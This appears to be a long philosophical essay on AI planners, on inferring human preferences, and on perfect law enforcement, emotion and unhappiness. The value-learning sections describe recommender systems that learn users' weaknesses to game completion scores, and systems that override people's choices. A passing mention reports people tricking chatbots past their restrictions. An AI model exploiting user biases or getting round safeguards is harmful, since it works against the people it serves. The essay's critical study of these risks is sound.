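They divide every explanation of behaviour into two parts. The reward function describes what a person wants. The planner turns those wants into actions, and contains all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. Since the system observes only the actions, it can change one part and still explain the same actions by changing the other.

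Suppose a woman orders cake every night. She may be a perfect planner who wants cake. She may be perfectly perverse, always choosing whatever is worst by her own standards, in which case she wants to avoid cake. Or she may want nothing at all and order cake out of habit. All three explanations predict the same orders, but a helpful system should bring her cake if the first is true and keep it away from her if the second is. If the third is true, nothing the system brings will matter to her.

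More observation would not help. Suppose the system learns that she will cross town in the rain if the restaurant runs out of cake, and that in the mornings she tells her sister she wishes she could stop. If she is a perfect planner, she wants to cross town and wants to say those words to her sister. If she is a perverse planner, she wants to do neither. If she is a creature of habit, she just has a slightly longer list of habits. Her words are behaviour too, so the system cannot treat them as evidence of what she wants unless it already assumes something about how the two are related. In their proof, Armstrong and Mindermann allow the system to know exactly what she would do in every situation, and all three explanations still fit.

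An earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, applied to this problem, implies that whatever the system does, its loss would be at least half of the worst possible under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the facts equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. By this measure, a woman who perfectly defeats her own purposes is not complicated at all, even though she sounds it, so Occam's razor may not help as much as it seems likely to.

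Any explanation that correctly predicts the woman's orders contains a description of her behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest such description. The three odd explanations add very little to that shortest description, so they are among the shortest explanations possible. The perfect planner explanation, for example, adds roughly "she wants to do exactly this, and does".

A friend would probably explain her differently, saying that she loves cake, also wants to be healthy, and gives in when she is tired. This explanation has to specify how much she cares about each thing and how much tiredness weakens her, so it is probably longer, and Occam's razor would count against it. Even if the system considered this explanation, it could reverse everything she wants and also reverse the way she pursues it. The predictions would stay the same and the program would grow by only a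 few symbols, so the system cannot use simplicity to decide whether to help her eat less cake or more.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the results about the odd explanations and the twin for programming languages in which a few basic operations are short. They conjecture, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are longer, and support this with evidence about how complicated human biases are. Someone could design a language in which the friend's explanation was the shortest, but would first have to know the right answer.

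People can understand each other, so they must be using something besides observation and simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a normative assumption, meaning one about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable behaviour. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives several examples. One is that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and not having a good time. Another is that moral values matter more than tastes.

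A system that assumed people mean what they say when calm would conclude that the woman wants less cake, while one that assumed people want whatever they will cross town for would conclude that she wants more. Further data about her could make either system more confident, but would not show which assumption was right.

Examining how someone reaches a decision might help show what they want. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet with a very strong hand. She may want his money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to charm him by letting him win, having judged from his confidence that his hand is even better. A look at her calculations would show whether she was counting cards or studying Bob. But an observer would first need to know what each part of the calculation refers to, and those parts are not labelled in the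 brain.

Some corrections are uncontroversial because people share the assumptions behind them. In bail decisions, for example, the law specifies what judges are supposed to predict. But judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, and one person's judgement can change from one conversation to the next. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about a famous puzzle in which many people's choices break the standard rules for decisions under risk. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An AI system that corrects errors relies on somebody's answer to such questions, and its designers should be able to say whose answer it is.

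### The person underneath

Preference correction assumes that a person's mistakes hide consistent preferences that can be recovered. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden dispute this in a 2016 paper, *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They argue that economists who treat departures from rational choice theory as mistakes picture a rational being trapped inside a psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe such a being exists.

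Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden use an example from Sunstein and Richard Thaler, a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever is displayed most prominently. Joe, a customer, takes the cake when the cake is at the front and the fruit when the fruit is. They question the usual view that Joe really prefers one of them and that the display causes a mistake on some days. Joe knows what cake and fruit are. Seeing the cake first makes him want it more, so he takes it. Even with unlimited intelligence, attention and self-control, he might reason perfectly and still find that his desire depended on the display, because working out how to get what he wants need not settle which dessert he wants.

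On this view, a system that corrects Joe's choice invents a preference for him. The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that economists can correct particular distortions without believing in a rational agent inside every customer. If Joe is allergic to nuts and takes a cake without knowing it contains them, a warning corrects a factual error. Hausman's reply seems right, but it limits correction to cases where someone can identify the error, and the position of the cake gave Joe no false belief.

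Yudkowsky's 2004 paper *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* proposes a much more ambitious kind of correction, in which a very powerful AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, and were more the people they wished they were. The AI would act on these improved wishes wherever they agreed. In the paper's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his words, but he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was.

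This proposal is based on what the actual Joe would come to want through learning and reflection, so it does not depend on a rational Joe who already exists. But that process might have several outcomes. If Joe read about heart disease first and great pastry chefs second, he might end up wanting fruit, but if he read about them in the other order, he might want cake. Knowing every fact would not necessarily help, because he could still care about both health and pleasure without any settled way of weighing them.

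Yudkowsky anticipated part of this. He called self-contradiction in what a person would want "muddle", and thought the AI should act only where people's improved wishes were clear and broadly agreed. He also wanted a higher standard for making people do something than for stopping them from doing something they would regret. Under these rules, the AI would leave Joe's dessert alone. Contradictions would limit what the AI did, whereas the town's planner had to resolve them.

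Yudkowsky's proposal resembles the promise made by the Underground Man's gentlemen, that his will would come to agree, of its own accord, with his real interests. Yudkowsky has a better answer to him than they had, because he thought people's wishes about how they are extrapolated should count too. If the Underground Man would still want to put out his tongue after learning everything relevant, the system should take that wish seriously. But the system would be predicting what he would want, and he would have no simple way to check the prediction.

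Kazeev and Phan object that the proposal still makes what people would want the final test. If the AI concluded that wiser people would approve of a kind lie, it would tell the lie. Their own system would refuse to lie, whatever anyone's improved self might want. Its honesty would protect people partly because it would not depend on a theory of what better versions of them would be like.

### Knowing people's weaknesses

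A system that learns to distinguish people's values from their errors also learns how to exploit the errors. Gorman and Armstrong built a simulation to show this. Each day, a recommender chose one of 1,000 videos for a user and scored a point if the user watched it to the end. Every video had five features related to users' values, such as genre and storyline, and five tricks that exploit their irrationality, such as cliff-hangers.

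The chance that a user finished a video was e^(−v − t), where v was the squared distance between the video and the user's values, and t was the squared distance between the video's tricks and the ones that worked on that user. Watching was worth 10 − 100v to the user, compared with doing something else. A video with v = 0.05 and t = 0.6 would be worth 5 to the user, who would finish it 52 per cent of the time. A video with v = 0.2 and t = 0.1 would be worth −10, but the user would finish it 74 per cent of the time. A recommender scored on completed videos would choose the second video, even though it would leave the user worse off.

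In the simulation, users finished about 77 per cent of videos when the recommender had accurate information on both their values and their irrationalities, but the average value to them was about −2.4. When the recommender chose the video closest to their values, they finished only 46 per cent but gained about 3 on average.

Gorman and Armstrong also tested recommenders that started with information about either users' values or their irrationalities, but not both. The two kinds of information were equally useful for getting users to finish videos. But the recommender that started with values did the least harm of those scored on completions, because it had to offer people something they liked. It became more harmful as it learned their irrationalities. The other recommender exploited those irrationalities fully from the start, then became less harmful as it learned what people valued.

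These numbers come from formulas that Gorman and Armstrong chose. The formulas define the tricks as worthless to users, although many viewers enjoy cliff-hangers. Real recommenders also do not receive a list of values and tricks. The main argument does not depend on the numbers. Someone who knows a person's values has to offer something the person values, whereas someone who knows only the person's weaknesses can exploit them without giving anything in return. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that AI systems should learn values directly rather than learn biases first and deduce values from them. Armstrong's earlier result implies that learning values directly would also require normative assumptions.

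The danger does not entirely disappear even if a system correctly identifies what a person wants, a case Armstrong and Mindermann consider in an appendix to their paper. If she is less than perfectly rational, she will sometimes choose badly by her own standards, and the system can always raise its score by making those choices for her or by changing how she makes them. Its objective does not limit it to giving advice unless that objective also gives weight to her running her own life. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their mathematics does not yet capture ideas such as self-determination.

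Sunstein's choice engine would have to deal with both dangers. To help the driver who forgets about fuel costs, it needs information about that weakness, and a dealer trying to sell a car that uses a lot of fuel would pay for the same information. Sunstein warns that self-interested companies could use such systems to exploit the biases they are meant to correct. An engine that showed running costs to every customer could help her without keeping a record of her weakness, though it would also give careful buyers information they already had.

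## Mischief, eccentricity and perfect enforcement

A student who puts a traffic cone on a statue's head usually knows what he is doing and is pleased with it afterwards, unlike a viewer who stays up for one more cliff-hanger and may wish the next morning that she had gone to bed. The student has made no mistake by his own standards, so any objection has to rest on the prank's effects on other people or on the rule against it. Police have always enforced such rules loosely because they could not watch everyone. Cameras and AI software are making it easy to notice every small offence.

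### Five small offences

Suppose two office workers wrap a colleague's desk in foil while he is on holiday. A woman crosses an empty street against a red signal at two in the morning. A teenager sprays his name on a railway bridge. Protesters sit down in a council office and refuse to leave. A man tells his insurer he has lost an umbrella that is hanging in his hall.

All of these people break a rule or an expectation in a small way, and decide for themselves that it need not apply to them. That seems worth something in the woman's case, because the signal is there to prevent collisions and she can see there is nothing to collide with. But the man with the umbrella has also decided for himself, and the only result is that other customers pay for it. So what the five cases share is not enough to make them worth protecting.

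Some of them may be worth protecting for other reasons. The foil is funny, and teasing can be a sign of affection, though it would be cruel if the colleague were already being bullied. The graffiti might be good art, but the railway company still has to pay someone to remove it. The protesters may be right about the council.

Detection would also affect them differently, since insurance fraud works only if nobody notices, while a sit-in needs an audience. Protesters identified by a camera could still sit down and accept arrest, as followers of Gandhi and Martin Luther King did, but a door that stayed locked to them would prevent the protest. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) discusses such barriers as "impossibility structures", a term from the legal scholar Michael Rich. Rich's main example, a car that measures the driver's blood alcohol and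 makes drunk driving impossible, is much easier to welcome than a door that blocks protest.

### Mill's two arguments

The philosopher John Stuart Mill made the best-known defence of eccentricity in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought people did not yet know enough about how to live, so they should be free to make "experiments of living", whose results others could see and copy. He accepted that few of these experiments would improve on existing practice, but thought human life would become "a stagnant pool" without the people who made those few. He added that when most people are afraid to be different, even an eccentric with nothing to teach helps others by weakening the pressure to conform.

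Mill's historical evidence is thin. He asserted that the amount of eccentricity in a society has generally been proportional to its genius and moral courage. He also claimed that custom had stopped progress across the whole of the East, which few historians would now accept.

A planner that cared only about results could still agree with him. In a town of 100,000 people, 1,000 might try some odd way of living for a year and lose an average of one unit of wellbeing each, or 1,000 units in total. If one of these trials leads to a habit that gives every resident an extra tenth of a unit a year, the town gains 10,000 units every year from then on. But the planner would value its eccentrics only as a means of finding improvements. It would favour the trials that looked most promising, and support fewer of them as improvements became rarer. Yudkowsky's ideal optimiser likewise explored at first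 and then repeated its best method.

Mill's other argument is that people develop perception, judgement and self-control only by making choices, just as they develop muscles only by using them. He granted that someone who let others choose his plan of life might be guided along a good path and kept out of harm's way, but asked what such a person's "comparative worth as a human being" would be. He also thought that if a person has reasonable common sense and experience, his own way of life is best because it is "his own mode". On this argument, a man who spends a year living by candlelight may still gain something even if he persuades nobody to copy him, and a planner would have no reason to stop him once the useful discoveries had been made.

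This second argument, however, protects the act of choosing, and people can choose to be ordinary. A woman who thinks hard about how to live and then settles for a semi-detached house and a pension has used her judgement as much as the man with the candles. Mill accepted that following custom intelligently is better than following it blindly. He expected free people to differ because their characters differ, but if that prediction turned out to be wrong, his argument would give no reason to make people eccentric.

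Neither argument gives mischief much protection. Mill defended freedom in conduct that concerns only the person himself, and he insisted that a person must not make himself "a nuisance to other people". The man with the candles passes this test, and so does the woman on the empty street, although she breaks a law. The graffiti fails it, and the foil may fail too, depending on how the colleague reacts.

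### Breaking a law before changing it

The law has often forbidden acts that harmed nobody else. *We Should All Have Something To Hide*, by the security developer Moxie Marlinspike (2013), argues that reform in such cases depends on people who break the law and get away with it. Minnesota legalised same-sex marriage in 2013, but until 2001 its sodomy laws had in effect made homosexuality illegal. Colorado and Washington had recently legalised cannabis. Marlinspike argues that if the police in these states had caught every offender since the 1850s, nobody there would have used cannabis or seen a same-sex relationship, and voters would probably not have legalised either.

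Marlinspike argues that being free to argue for the changes would not have had the same effect as seeing or trying another way of living, because people's desires depend on what they have experienced.

His claim that lawbreaking was necessary for reform is too strong. Wyoming gave women the vote in 1869 without women having first voted there illegally. Legislators in a perfectly policed Minnesota could also have learned from France, which had stopped treating sodomy as a crime in 1791. But meeting a same-sex couple next door is probably more likely to change someone's mind than reading about France, so the weaker claim that lawbreaking makes reform easier and quicker seems right.

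Complete secrecy would not have helped either, because a couple who hid from everyone would have changed nobody's mind. They needed friends and relatives who knew about them, and police who either did not know or did not act. Perfect enforcement would make that impossible, because the authorities would punish any offence the neighbours could see.

President Ulysses Grant took nearly the opposite view in his 1869 inaugural address, saying that strict enforcement was the most effective way he knew to get bad laws repealed. He may be right about laws that most people break. If a country fined drivers every time they sped, voters would probably demand higher limits within weeks. But when a law burdens a minority, strict enforcement gives the majority no such reason to object, and it removes the people who might have persuaded the majority to change the law.

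Marlinspike's argument therefore supports leaving some room to break unjust or foolish laws, but not mischief in general. Insurance fraud, for example, will not turn out to have been harmless. The harm done by lax enforcement also varies enormously between laws, which weakens the reply that every law needs some slack because nobody can tell in advance which ones are mistaken. Very little happens if the police miss some jaywalkers. When they ignored violence within families, the victims suffered and nobody learned a better way to live.

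Reformers learn nothing from the cone on the statue, and it takes a council worker ten minutes to remove. If the prank is worth tolerating, it is because people enjoy it, and that is a reason to make the penalty small or have none, even if every prankster is detected.

### A speed limit in code

To enforce a law perfectly, somebody first has to turn it into a program. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested how hard this is with a speed limit, which looks like one of the easiest laws to automate. The limit is a number, and speeding is usually a strict liability offence, which means nobody has to prove what the offender intended, as the Oxford Uehiro blog's *Strict-ish liability?* explains.

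Shay and colleagues fitted a car with a sensor that recorded its speed during a commute of about an hour. They gave the data to 52 programmers, who each worked alone to write a program that issued mock tickets. One group had instructions to enforce the letter of the law, and another to enforce its intent. A third group worked from a detailed, legally reviewed specification.

Beyer (2023) reports in *Can We Harness AI?* that the group enforcing the letter of the law issued 498 tickets for a 66-minute drive, or about one every eight seconds. The driver rarely broke the limit of 55 miles per hour and never exceeded it by more than 10. The group enforcing the law's intent issued hardly any tickets. Individual programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit. Giving one group a specification reduced the differences among its programs but did not remove them.

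A passage from the paper, reproduced on the forum Slashdot, explains one source of the spread. The programmers had to decide whether each reading above the limit was a separate offence, or whether an unbroken run of them counted as one. An officer with a radar gun rarely faces this question, because he measures a car's speed once and then stops it.

The police stationed at most two cars on any day on the road in the experiment, and often none, as Hartzog and colleagues point out in their later article. They argue that legislators wrote many laws assuming that enforcement would be expensive and patchy. If the fine for speeding is £100 and the police catch one offence in 500, an offence costs the driver 20p on average. If a camera catches every offence and the fine stays the same, the average rises to £100 without anyone having voted for a harsher law.

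Legislators could cut the fine to 20p, so that 498 tickets would come to £99.60. This would restore the old average, but some drivers might then see the fine as a small charge for driving fast. A commuter would also still get the same fine as a father taking a badly injured child to hospital, even though the father may have a legal defence of necessity.

To deal with these problems, Hartzog and colleagues propose that whenever a government automates one stage of enforcement (surveillance, analysis or action), it should deliberately keep or add human involvement and inefficiency elsewhere. In Modesto, California, a police officer checked every case that the city's red-light cameras sent him, usually about 40 each morning, and rejected around 20 per cent. Iowa City went further and banned automatic traffic enforcement unless an officer saw the offence and issued the ticket on the spot.

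The Australian state of Queensland uses AI-assisted cameras to look for drivers who are holding phones or not wearing seat belts. The state's audit office examined the system in a 2025 report on the ethical risks of AI. Software sorts through the photographs, and people review the suspected offences before the state issues a fine, but the reviewers can be lenient only when a driver's reason is visible in the photograph. It would also be hard to justify letting more people text while driving on the grounds that society can learn from rule-breaking.

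Hartzog and colleagues also make a more philosophical argument, that people who cannot break the law are not really law-abiding because they have not chosen to obey. That seems true of someone who has never had a choice about anything. But a shopkeeper who locks her door at night does not make her neighbours any less honest, since they have plenty of other chances to steal. The argument counts against a society that makes nearly all wrongdoing impossible, but hardly at all against a car that will not start for a drunk driver.

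### Who gets away with it

Police officers have long decided which small offences to tolerate, and they have not treated everyone equally. A student at a famous university who climbs a statue may get a warning, while a teenager from a poor estate who does the same gets a criminal record. Hartzog and colleagues acknowledge this problem and quote the legal scholar Elizabeth Joh, who argues that stereotyping is especially dangerous in policing because of the authority officers hold. She also observes that officers often use traffic stops as a pretext to look for other crimes. If cameras replaced the stops, officers would lose that pretext.

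Jaywalking in New York City shows how uneven tolerance of rule-breaking can be. New Yorkers constantly crossed against the lights, and the police seldom did anything about it. But when the city legalised jaywalking in 2024, the council member who sponsored the change pointed out that more than 90 per cent of people ticketed the previous year were Black or Latino. Cameras that fined everyone would have been fairer, at least if the city had not put most of them in poor districts. Legalisation was also fairer, and it left people free to cross.

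Where a rule is worth keeping, a government could make leniency equal by making it random. A camera could ignore nine out of ten minor offences, chosen by lot, so that every driver had the same chance of getting away with one. It could not recognise a driver with a good excuse, such as a father on his way to hospital, so drivers would still need a person to hear their appeals.

Perfect detection with selective punishment would be worse than either patchy policing or uniform fines. Marlinspike cites estimates that federal criminal law in the United States fills about 27,000 pages and draws on nearly 10,000 regulations. One provision makes it a crime to possess a lobster below a certain size, even if somebody gave it to you. He argues that if officials could see everything everyone did, they would have grounds to punish almost anyone they chose. An AI system that recorded every offence and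 left officials to decide which to pursue would preserve the unfairness of police discretion and extend it to many more people.

### Becoming hard to predict

Some writers want people to resist prediction, whether or not they break any law. In *You Must Become an Algorithmic Problem* (2025), Marichal argues that people have made an unspoken bargain with technology companies, accepting classification and becoming predictable in return for an online world that is easier to cope with. He wants them to renegotiate it by becoming harder to classify and demanding algorithms that encourage play and creativity.

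A passage he has reprinted from the book is about whether AI could do for the social sciences what AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, did for biology. On this view, predicting people requires only enough data, storage and computing power. Unlike proteins, people may react to a published prediction, but a company can keep its predictions private, as the forecaster did with her sealed envelope. Someone who behaves oddly to confuse the system may just give its engineers a useful training example.

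Unpredictability is also a poor measure of what Marichal wants to protect, which is people's ability to reflect on their lives and change them. A woman who picks films by rolling dice is hard for a recommender to predict, but she is leaving her choices to chance. Another woman may have watched westerns every Friday for forty years because she loves them, and her taste is her own even though it is easy to predict. Being hard to classify can also hurt people. A lender may refuse an applicant whose records fit no familiar pattern, and a rich applicant can bear that more easily than a poor one. The demand for different algorithms is the more promising part of the proposal because it does not leave each person to bear the burden of resistance alone.

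Keturakis (2026), in *Artificial Stupidity as a Weapon Against Artificial Intelligence*, is more concerned with boredom than with autonomy. He starts from a 1950 article on chess programming by the mathematician Claude Shannon. As Keturakis reads it, Shannon saw that a machine that calculated well enough to win would also make the game dull. Keturakis fears that writing novels and other activities will become dull in the same way once a machine can finish them in minutes, because people value the process as well as the result.

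Keturakis's remedy is deliberate stupidity, or using technology wrongly on purpose. He borrows the idea that stupidity has value from the novelist Robert Musil, who connected simple, honest stupidity with creativity in a 1937 lecture. One of Keturakis's examples is the artist Micheál O'Connell, who goes into shops, uses the automated tills to buy nothing, and leaves with proof that he did. Keturakis also praises people who trick chatbots into ignoring their restrictions, but he gives little weight to the harm that some of those restrictions prevent.

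Chess has turned out better than he fears. Computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, but millions of people still play each other. The poker players who memorised solvers' tables are a more worrying case, because the solvers changed how they played.

Keturakis takes much of his evidence from computer games, where a perfect opponent would see everything and never miss. He cites the designer Sid Meier, who thought that people keep playing only if they feel they will win at least every other time. Meier had to weaken a villain in *Pirates!* after players complained that the character was almost unbeatable. In other games, enemies hide behind explosives or fail to notice a player standing in front of them. Some of these lapses look more like programming faults than design, though Keturakis thinks it wrong to dismiss them as oversights. Designers who added mistakes on purpose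 did so because players enjoyed them. This counts against premise 2, since a system with enjoyment in its objective may have good reason to leave room for stupidity.

Musil would probably have disliked the remedy because, as Keturakis admits, he condemned stupidity that intelligent people adopt on purpose. Keturakis replies that Musil was thinking of the crowds who supported the Nazis, and that technology has since changed the world so much that deliberate stupidity has become defensible. That may excuse O'Connell, who wastes a little of a shop's time, but it is a weaker excuse for breaking things that other people need.

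Keturakis calls deliberate stupidity a "weapon of the weak", James C. Scott's phrase for small acts of resistance by people who cannot risk a rebellion, but he does not claim that it will stop AI. He compares it to the advice in *Processed World*, a magazine founded in 1981 that told office workers how to sabotage their equipment. By his own account, employers soon found and repaired the faults, the work still had to be done, and the main benefit to the saboteurs was feeling better.

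## Emotion, unhappiness and struggle

Sabotage made the office workers feel better, but a planner that took feelings into account could offer them a less destructive outlet or treat their anger directly. Prashant Bhushan, who sees emotion as an obstacle to intelligence, would presumably prefer to treat the anger. Whether that would leave anyone worse off depends partly on what emotions do for people.

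### The gambling task

The neurologist Antonio Damasio thinks people need emotion to decide well. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), he describes patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region in the lower front of the brain. They remained intelligent but felt little and made disastrous decisions. Damasio once offered one of them two dates for his next appointment. The man spent most of half an hour listing reasons for and against each, until Damasio chose one for him, and he said that was fine. The day before, he had driven calmly over ice to reach the laboratory, while another driver braked in panic and skidded off the road.

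Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis. When people consider an option, their bodies react in a way that reflects how similar options have turned out before, and this gut feeling marks the option as good or bad. Without such markers, the patient had to compare every option with every other.

Damasio, Antoine Bechara and colleagues tested the idea with a card game now known as the Iowa gambling task. A player draws 100 cards from four decks, without knowing how the decks differ. Every card in two of the decks wins $100, and every card in the other two wins $50, but some cards also carry a loss. In one of the $100 decks, for example, ten cards win $1,000 in total, but one of them also loses $1,250. On average, both $100 decks cost the player $25 a card, and both $50 decks earn the player $25.

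In a 1997 experiment, the researchers measured how much players sweated, and paused the game after the first 20 cards and every ten cards after that to ask what they knew about it. Healthy players sweated more when about to draw from a bad deck, apparently before they knew it was bad. The researchers concluded that unconscious feelings had guided these players to the good decks. Patients with ventromedial damage did not develop this response, and kept drawing from the bad decks even when they could identify them.

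Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the open-ended questions had missed much of what players knew. They had 20 students play the game and answer detailed questions, such as how they would rate each deck, what they expected it to pay, and which deck they would choose if they could use only one. At every pause, including the first, most players named one of the two decks that had paid them best so far. Almost everyone who chose well could also give figures that justified the choice. If anything, players were better at naming the good decks than at choosing them. Another 20 students, who answered the original open-ended questions, seemed to know much less.

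Maia and McClelland give other explanations for the sweating and the patients' losses. Players may sweat because a deck is risky. In a version of the game where the good decks had the bigger swings, players sweated more before drawing from them, and still preferred them. The patients may lose because they have trouble dropping a habit. The $100 decks look best at first, and one of them pays out nine times in a row before its first loss. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards to remove this early advantage, patients did as well as healthy players.

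Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that Maia and McClelland had tested no patients and had not measured skin conductance. Maia and McClelland had said that their results neither disproved the hypothesis nor showed that players acted on the knowledge they reported. Their critique mainly weakens the idea that bodily signals come before conscious knowledge of which decks are bad. Emotion could still help people act on what they know, which the patients who named the bad decks and then drew from them evidently failed to do.

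Even if Damasio is right, his argument gives a planner little reason to preserve emotion. He argues that emotion helps people decide, but someone else can decide for them, as Damasio did when he picked the appointment. Defending emotion in a society run by AI systems therefore requires some other reason to value it.

### Resentment and gratitude

In his 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*, the philosopher P. F. Strawson said that people care enormously about whether others regard them with goodwill, ill will or indifference. Resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings are all responses to these attitudes. If a man treads on someone's hand, it hurts as much when he slips as when he does it out of contempt, but the victim resents him only if he did it out of contempt.

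The victim can stop resenting the man in two ways. She might learn that he slipped, and go on seeing him as an ordinary person who meant no harm. Or she might learn that he is severely deluded, and begin to think about how to manage, treat or train him. Strawson called the second response the objective attitude. It can be kind, and it leaves room for pity and some forms of love, but it excludes resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and the kind of love that two adults feel for each other. Strawson wrote that one can fight such a person but "cannot quarrel with him", and can talk to him but cannot reason with him.

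Strawson asked whether people should give up resentment and gratitude if the laws of nature determine everything anyone does. He doubted they could, though he thought anyone can take the objective attitude for a while, sometimes just to escape "the strains of involvement". Joseph Frank reads the Underground Man as having argued himself into taking that attitude towards everybody.

An AI planner designed to help people do well might seem bound to take the same attitude, because it treats their reactions as things to predict and influence. When a man keeps shouting at his sister, the planner looks for whatever will stop the shouting most efficiently, whether that is an argument, a better night's sleep or a sedative. It gives him the argument only if that works best. A friend who reasons with him also hopes he will stop, but she would not drug him if her argument failed, and she has to accept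 that he might convince her.

A designer could, however, allow the planner to influence people only by giving them reasons they can check. The planner would then achieve less, because some people would go on shouting, but it could still be benevolent. The objective attitude is also harmless in much public business. An engineer who times a pedestrian crossing can think of people as a flow with an average walking speed without insulting anyone.

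The more important question is whether people come to treat each other this way. The sister's phone assistant might tell her that her brother has slept badly, that he will be calmer in an hour, and that she should mention their mother. She follows the advice and the shouting stops, but she has handled him as a nurse might handle a difficult patient, without answering his complaint. If he is using an assistant too, neither of them is really talking to the other. Similarly, if a husband's phone detects that his wife is sad and chooses, orders and sends her flowers, she can enjoy them but has less to thank him for.

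Some philosophers would welcome the loss of resentment. Derk Pereboom argues in *Living Without Free Will* (2001) that people could give it up, and that sorrow at being wronged, love and much of gratitude would survive without it. Resentment keeps many feuds going, so an AI planner that reduced it might do a lot of good. Forgiveness would be harder to keep, since on the usual view it means giving up resentment towards someone who deserved it.

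### The Controller and the Savage

The best-known argument about unhappiness is in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932). The World State keeps its citizens content by conditioning them from before birth and supplying a drug called soma. One of its rulers, Mustapha Mond, debates this arrangement with John, known as the Savage, who grew up outside the World State with a volume of Shakespeare.

In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, John asks Mustapha Mond, a World Controller, why the State bans *Othello*. Mond replies that nobody would understand it, because tragedies need instability and people in the World State get what they want and never want what they can't get. He admits that *Othello* is better than the entertainments that have replaced it, and he gave up physics to become a Controller. He argues that everyone can be happy only in a stable society, that strong passions, great art,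 free science and religion all threaten stability, and that happiness is worth more than those things.

Mond answers the objection that people need strong feelings for their health by describing a monthly treatment that gives every citizen the bodily effects of fear and rage, without the inconveniences. John says he likes the inconveniences. He wants God, poetry, real danger, freedom, goodness and sin. Mond tells him he is claiming the right to be unhappy, and John agrees. Mond then lists what else this involves, including old age, cancer, typhoid, hunger and torture, and John claims them all.

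He could mean that suffering is good, that other good things depend on it, or that people have a right to risk it. Each claim needs its own defence. The novel gives some reason to attribute all three to him, since he later moves to a lighthouse and whips himself.

Suffering does not seem good in itself. A night of toothache that teaches nobody anything is simply bad, and a dentist who could prevent it has no reason not to.

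A stronger argument is that good things depend on suffering or the chance of it. Bravery does by definition, since nobody can be brave without facing danger. Love seems to as well, because a man who would feel nothing if his wife died probably does not love her. Art seems to need less suffering than it depicts. Shakespeare could write about a jealous murderer without being one, and his audience needs only enough jealousy to follow the plot. This gives a planner a reason to leave people some jealousy, but not to preserve diseases such as typhoid.

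Even when a good depends on suffering, it doesn't always justify that suffering. Nurses may show extraordinary compassion in an epidemic, but nobody would start an epidemic to produce more compassion. If a planner abolished disease, people would lose their chances to show that compassion, and they would be right to accept the loss.

People can have a right to risk suffering even if suffering does no good. A climber can insist on her right to climb without believing that falling would benefit her. The right has limits, and John exceeds them when he claims the right to catch typhoid, because he could infect his neighbours. Most people might hardly use the right. The State's citizens could go on taking soma while John read *Othello*, and Mond would object only because too many of them might want to join him.

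Huxley made the debate easier for John by having the State stunt the intelligence of its lower castes before birth. A planner could reduce unhappiness without doing this. In a foreword added in 1946, Huxley regretted giving John only a choice between the madness of the World State and a primitive life in the village he came from. He said that if he rewrote the book, he would include a sane alternative.

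### Removing the imagination

The World State mostly prevents people from wanting what they can't have. In Yevgeny Zamyatin's *We*, written in 1920 and 1921, a government does the same to adults with surgery. It regards imagination as the last obstacle to happiness, and its newspaper announces that doctors can destroy the centre of the imagination, a small lump in the brain, with three applications of X-rays.

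The narrator, D-503, an engineer, has fallen in love with a revolutionary, I-330, and at first refuses the operation because it would mean losing her. The authorities later seize him and operate, and he tells them everything he knows about the revolutionaries. He watches the government torture I-330, notices that her expression reminds him of something, and ends his diary confident that reason must win.

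The Underground Man said he would welcome losing all desire to stick out his tongue. D-503 has had almost exactly that done to him, and he is now calm and approves of the operation. A planner that measured people's satisfaction with its decisions would count this as a success, just as it would if it persuaded Ana and Ben that they had wanted a clinic all along.

D-503's approval afterwards cannot be enough to justify the operation. But many people also approve afterwards of treatment that changes what they want, such as a depressed woman whose medicine takes away her wish to die. Consent can't be the whole difference between the two cases. She may have asked for the medicine, and D-503 refused the operation, but doctors sometimes treat very ill patients against their will. The medicine also leaves her able to think about her life, including whether to go on taking it. The operation took away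 D-503's ability to imagine any other life, and with it his ability to regret what the doctors had done.

### The experience machine

Mond and John disagree about whether anything matters besides how people feel. Robert Nozick tried to settle this with a thought experiment in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Someone in the machine would think she was writing a great novel or making a friend while she floated in a tank with electrodes on her brain. She could choose her experiences in advance, but once inside she would not know they were unreal. Other people could use the machine too, so nobody would have to stay out to look after others.

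Nozick expected his readers to refuse to plug into the experience machine, and argued that they must therefore care about something besides experience. He suggested that people want to do things as well as feel that they are doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with a reality that nobody made. If he is right, a planner that measured only how people felt would ignore much of what they want.

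People might also refuse because they prefer whatever life they already have, a tendency known as status quo bias. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by reversing the question. He asked 72 students to imagine learning that they had been in an experience machine all along, and to choose between staying and returning to reality. Some of the students also read what was waiting for them outside.

| Real life outside the machine | Stay in the machine | Return to reality |
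|---|---|---|
| A prisoner in a maximum security prison | 87% | 13% |
| No information given | 46% | 54% |
| A multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |

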